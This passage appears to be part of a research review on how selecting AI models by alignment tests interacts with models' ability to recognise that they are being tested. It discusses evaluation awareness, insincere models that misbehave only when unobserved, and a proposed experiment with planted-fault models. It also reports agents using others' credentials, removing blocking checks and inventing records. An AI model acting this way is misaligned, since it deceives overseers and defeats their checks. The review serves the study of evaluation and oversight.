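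In a check, models trained on the test data itself scored 100% on both image tasks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. Training on the tests made them useless for predicting performance on new examples, whereas using them to choose among 30 versions damaged them slightly.

Selection had a small effect partly because models trained for the same task tend to make similar predictions, an explanation Fregonara and colleagues take from earlier work. Thirty versions therefore amount to far fewer than thirty independent attempts. The same applies to a developer's versions that share a base model.

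These studies are more reassuring about models being selected through luck than about models being selected because they behave well only when tested. The candidates labelled photographs or judged whether two sentences meant the same, and none could have recognised a test and behaved differently. Even the language models had at most 142 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot. We know of no comparable study of test reuse with large chatbots.

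### How well models can recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which were which. They first tried 20 ways of asking and used up to five that worked best for each model, because a question that worked for one model could leave another guessing.

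They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues summarise, used 1,000 records from 61 sources. Its best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of models working through tasks with tools. The two studies used different records, so their figures are not directly comparable.

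These scores may look too low to help an insincere model much. But suppose a model misbehaves only when it is fairly sure that nobody is testing it, and is cautious enough to misbehave in just 1% of tests. If its impressions of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how often it can misbehave in real use:

| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | Misbehaviour in real use |
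|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Lowest of Li and colleagues' models | 9% |
| 0.83 | Needham and colleagues' best, all records | 16% |
| 0.89 | Highest of Li and colleagues' models | 28% |
| 0.95 | Needham and colleagues' best, tasks with tools | 50% |

A developer that ran a thousand tests on such a model would see about ten failures and might take them for ordinary mistakes. The table shows the upper limit of these models' ability to recognise tests, because Li and colleagues asked them directly whether each record was a test. A model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is being tested, and the study did not measure whether any model behaves differently when it concludes that it is.

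Newer models could be better at recognising tests because of selection, training or both. The evidence about single models points to training. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training, with no screening of candidates involved. They also cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) for evidence that, during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about how evaluators would judge it.

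Training could therefore account for the rise in evaluation awareness from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and for a similar rise in Google's Gemini 4 Argon. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's safety report as showing much higher evaluation awareness, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one case, Argon reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. It passed, but this doesn't show whether it would have refrained if it had expected no research paper.

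### When recognising a test lowers the score

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study, published on 3 November 2026, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in real use. The researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, drew the real-use cases from similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

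The models remarked on being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material.

Guessing what the evaluator wants is one skill that helps a model pass tests. Suppose two models are equally inclined to heed warnings, but one guesses the purpose of the test correctly 80% of the time and the other 40%, and each makes the opposite guess the rest of the time. At the success rates above, the first would score about 54% and the second about 38%, so a developer choosing by this test would pick the better guesser. This assumes that the guess causes the difference in behaviour, but a model may also guess correctly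 because it has read the warning more carefully.

The most direct evidence on selection comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The scores were inaccurate for every model but put the models in roughly the right order, which is all a developer needs to choose among them. However, the study covered six models, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. The gap between test results and real use was also of the same kind in all six. An insincere model that did well only in tests would rank too high, and nothing suggests that any of the six was one.

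### The missing experiment

We know of no published experiment that selects among real models by alignment tests over several rounds and then checks the survivors with a test not used to select them. Eicher's simulation has several rounds but no real models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied automated researchers that worked with real models, and a separate audit checked the results. But the automated researchers chose training methods, so the effects of selection and training are mixed together, and nobody knew beforehand which models had hidden faults.

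*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a related kind of selection, among candidate answers rather than finished models. Researchers scored up to 16 answers to each prompt, selected among them by score and trained a model on the selected answers. Training on a single answer with no selection suppressed the model's habit of cheating for rewards as well as, or nearly as well as, any amount of selection. Higher-scoring answers were hardly more or less aligned than lower-scoring ones, so selecting by score could do little to change alignment. Selection among finished models could work differently.

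An experiment to settle the matter would start with models whose faults the researchers had planted. They could train 200 small models from one base, 160 to report faults in their own work and 40 to leave those faults out of their reports unless the task looks like a test. A second team, not told which models are which, would put all 200 through six screens and drop those that fail. A third team would then give the survivors a final check that neither of the other teams had seen. Because the researchers know which signs of a test the flawed models respond to, they can make sure the final check contains none of them.

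The result would mean little without other ways of choosing the same number of models for comparison:

| How the researchers choose | What the final check would reveal |
|---|---|
| By lot | How good the pool is without screening |
| The best scorers on one screen | Whether the other five screens help or hurt |
| Six screens in turn | Whether flawed models have become more common, and whether the survivors are worse than those chosen by lot |
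| By lot, after training the models that fail until they pass | How much harm comes from training instead of selection |

If the flawed models passed each screen 95% of the time and the others 80%, as in the three-type example, their share would rise from 20% to about 41% among roughly 70 survivors, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If the flawed models passed only 82% of the time, their share would reach only about 22%, and the researchers would need to start with nearly 4,000 models to be reasonably sure of detecting the change. Fregonara and colleagues trained nine times that many, so this is feasible for very small models.

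The main difficulty is model size, since the models that recognise tests best are also the most expensive to train. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. A developer could avoid both problems by keeping the variants it rejects, running all variants on the same sample of real work under close supervision, and checking whether those that passed the most tests also did best on that work. The comparison of six models with Codex records is a small step in this direction, but it did not include rejected variants or repeated screens.

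### Realistic tests

Developers try to make tests harder to recognise. One method, which OpenAI researchers described in 2025, takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model respond to the user's request instead. However, Li and colleagues found that conversations with different models looked test-like to different degrees, and that the differences remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. A new model that takes over an older model's conversation may therefore notice something odd about the earlier messages.

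According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that simulated replies from tools can reveal that a model is being tested if they contradict each other, even when the conversation is real. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Current tests seem easy to spot. On a set of current benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" to more than 83% of Li and colleagues' questions.

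No test can be realistic enough to eliminate suspicion, because models sometimes suspect a test even in real use. In the OpenAI study, they did so in 5% to 24% of real cases, which is about the lowest rate a realistic test could achieve. Some of this suspicion may be useful, since an insincere model that wrongly suspects a test will behave well.

Observing models in real use avoids the difficulty of making tests realistic, but it reveals faults only after they have happened. Unplanned incidents can also change a developer's estimate of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low, because of incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

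### Withheld and changing tests

A test that the developer did not use to train or select models can show whether good scores carry over. The evidence so far is that they carry over only a little. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models on a varied set of alignment tests and found an average correlation of 0.107 between pairs of tests. This is clearly above chance, but with a correlation that low, picking the best of ten models on one test would raise the expected score on another by only about 0.16 standard deviations.

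A weak correlation between test scores is partly good news for a developer worried about shared errors, since a single trick that worked on every test would make the scores rise and fall together. It also means that the tests measure mostly different qualities. A model could pass one test and do badly on a withheld one, without deceiving anybody, because the two concern different behaviour.

Changing the tests does not help unless the new ones measure quality better. Eicher simulated evaluators who rewrote their tests to target the deceptive beliefs that had become common. Rewriting the tests alone slightly reduced the good that the surviving models did. Evaluators who got better at telling good beliefs from those that only looked good cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining rewritten tests and better judgment with new variation among the models cut it by 8.7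 points and also increased the good they did.

In addition to fixed tests, OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for a model's faults. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. Such a search is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions because the agents adapt to the model. The faults they find are real, but the number they miss is unknown.

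Outside evaluators may soon be able to study selection more closely. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months, with access to some unreleased models and training checkpoints. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developer and whether strong tests can elicit this behaviour. This could help separate the effects of training from those of selection, though thezvi notes that the evaluators will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

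### Looking inside the model

Models recognise tests more often than they mention doing so. Apollo Research found that models which do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though they do not obviously behave as if unaware. Researchers have therefore looked for this recognition in models' internal activity. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and others that did this with a probe in Meta's Llama 3.3, and a later study that found the signal in four model families.

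Other cited studies, including Anthropic's own, went further by finding the pattern of activity in the model that goes with recognising a test, suppressing it and running the test again. This comes close to the thought experiment that defines sincerity. Suppressing the pattern changed the model's behaviour on safety tests, so recognising a test caused some of the earlier results and was not just a by-product of ability.

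This is the best evidence that any of these measures can separate a model's conduct from its skill at being tested. The evidence holds only if the method suppresses the whole signal and nothing else, which is hard to verify. Li and colleagues also note that outsiders cannot use such methods on the leading closed models, because the companies do not release the weights.
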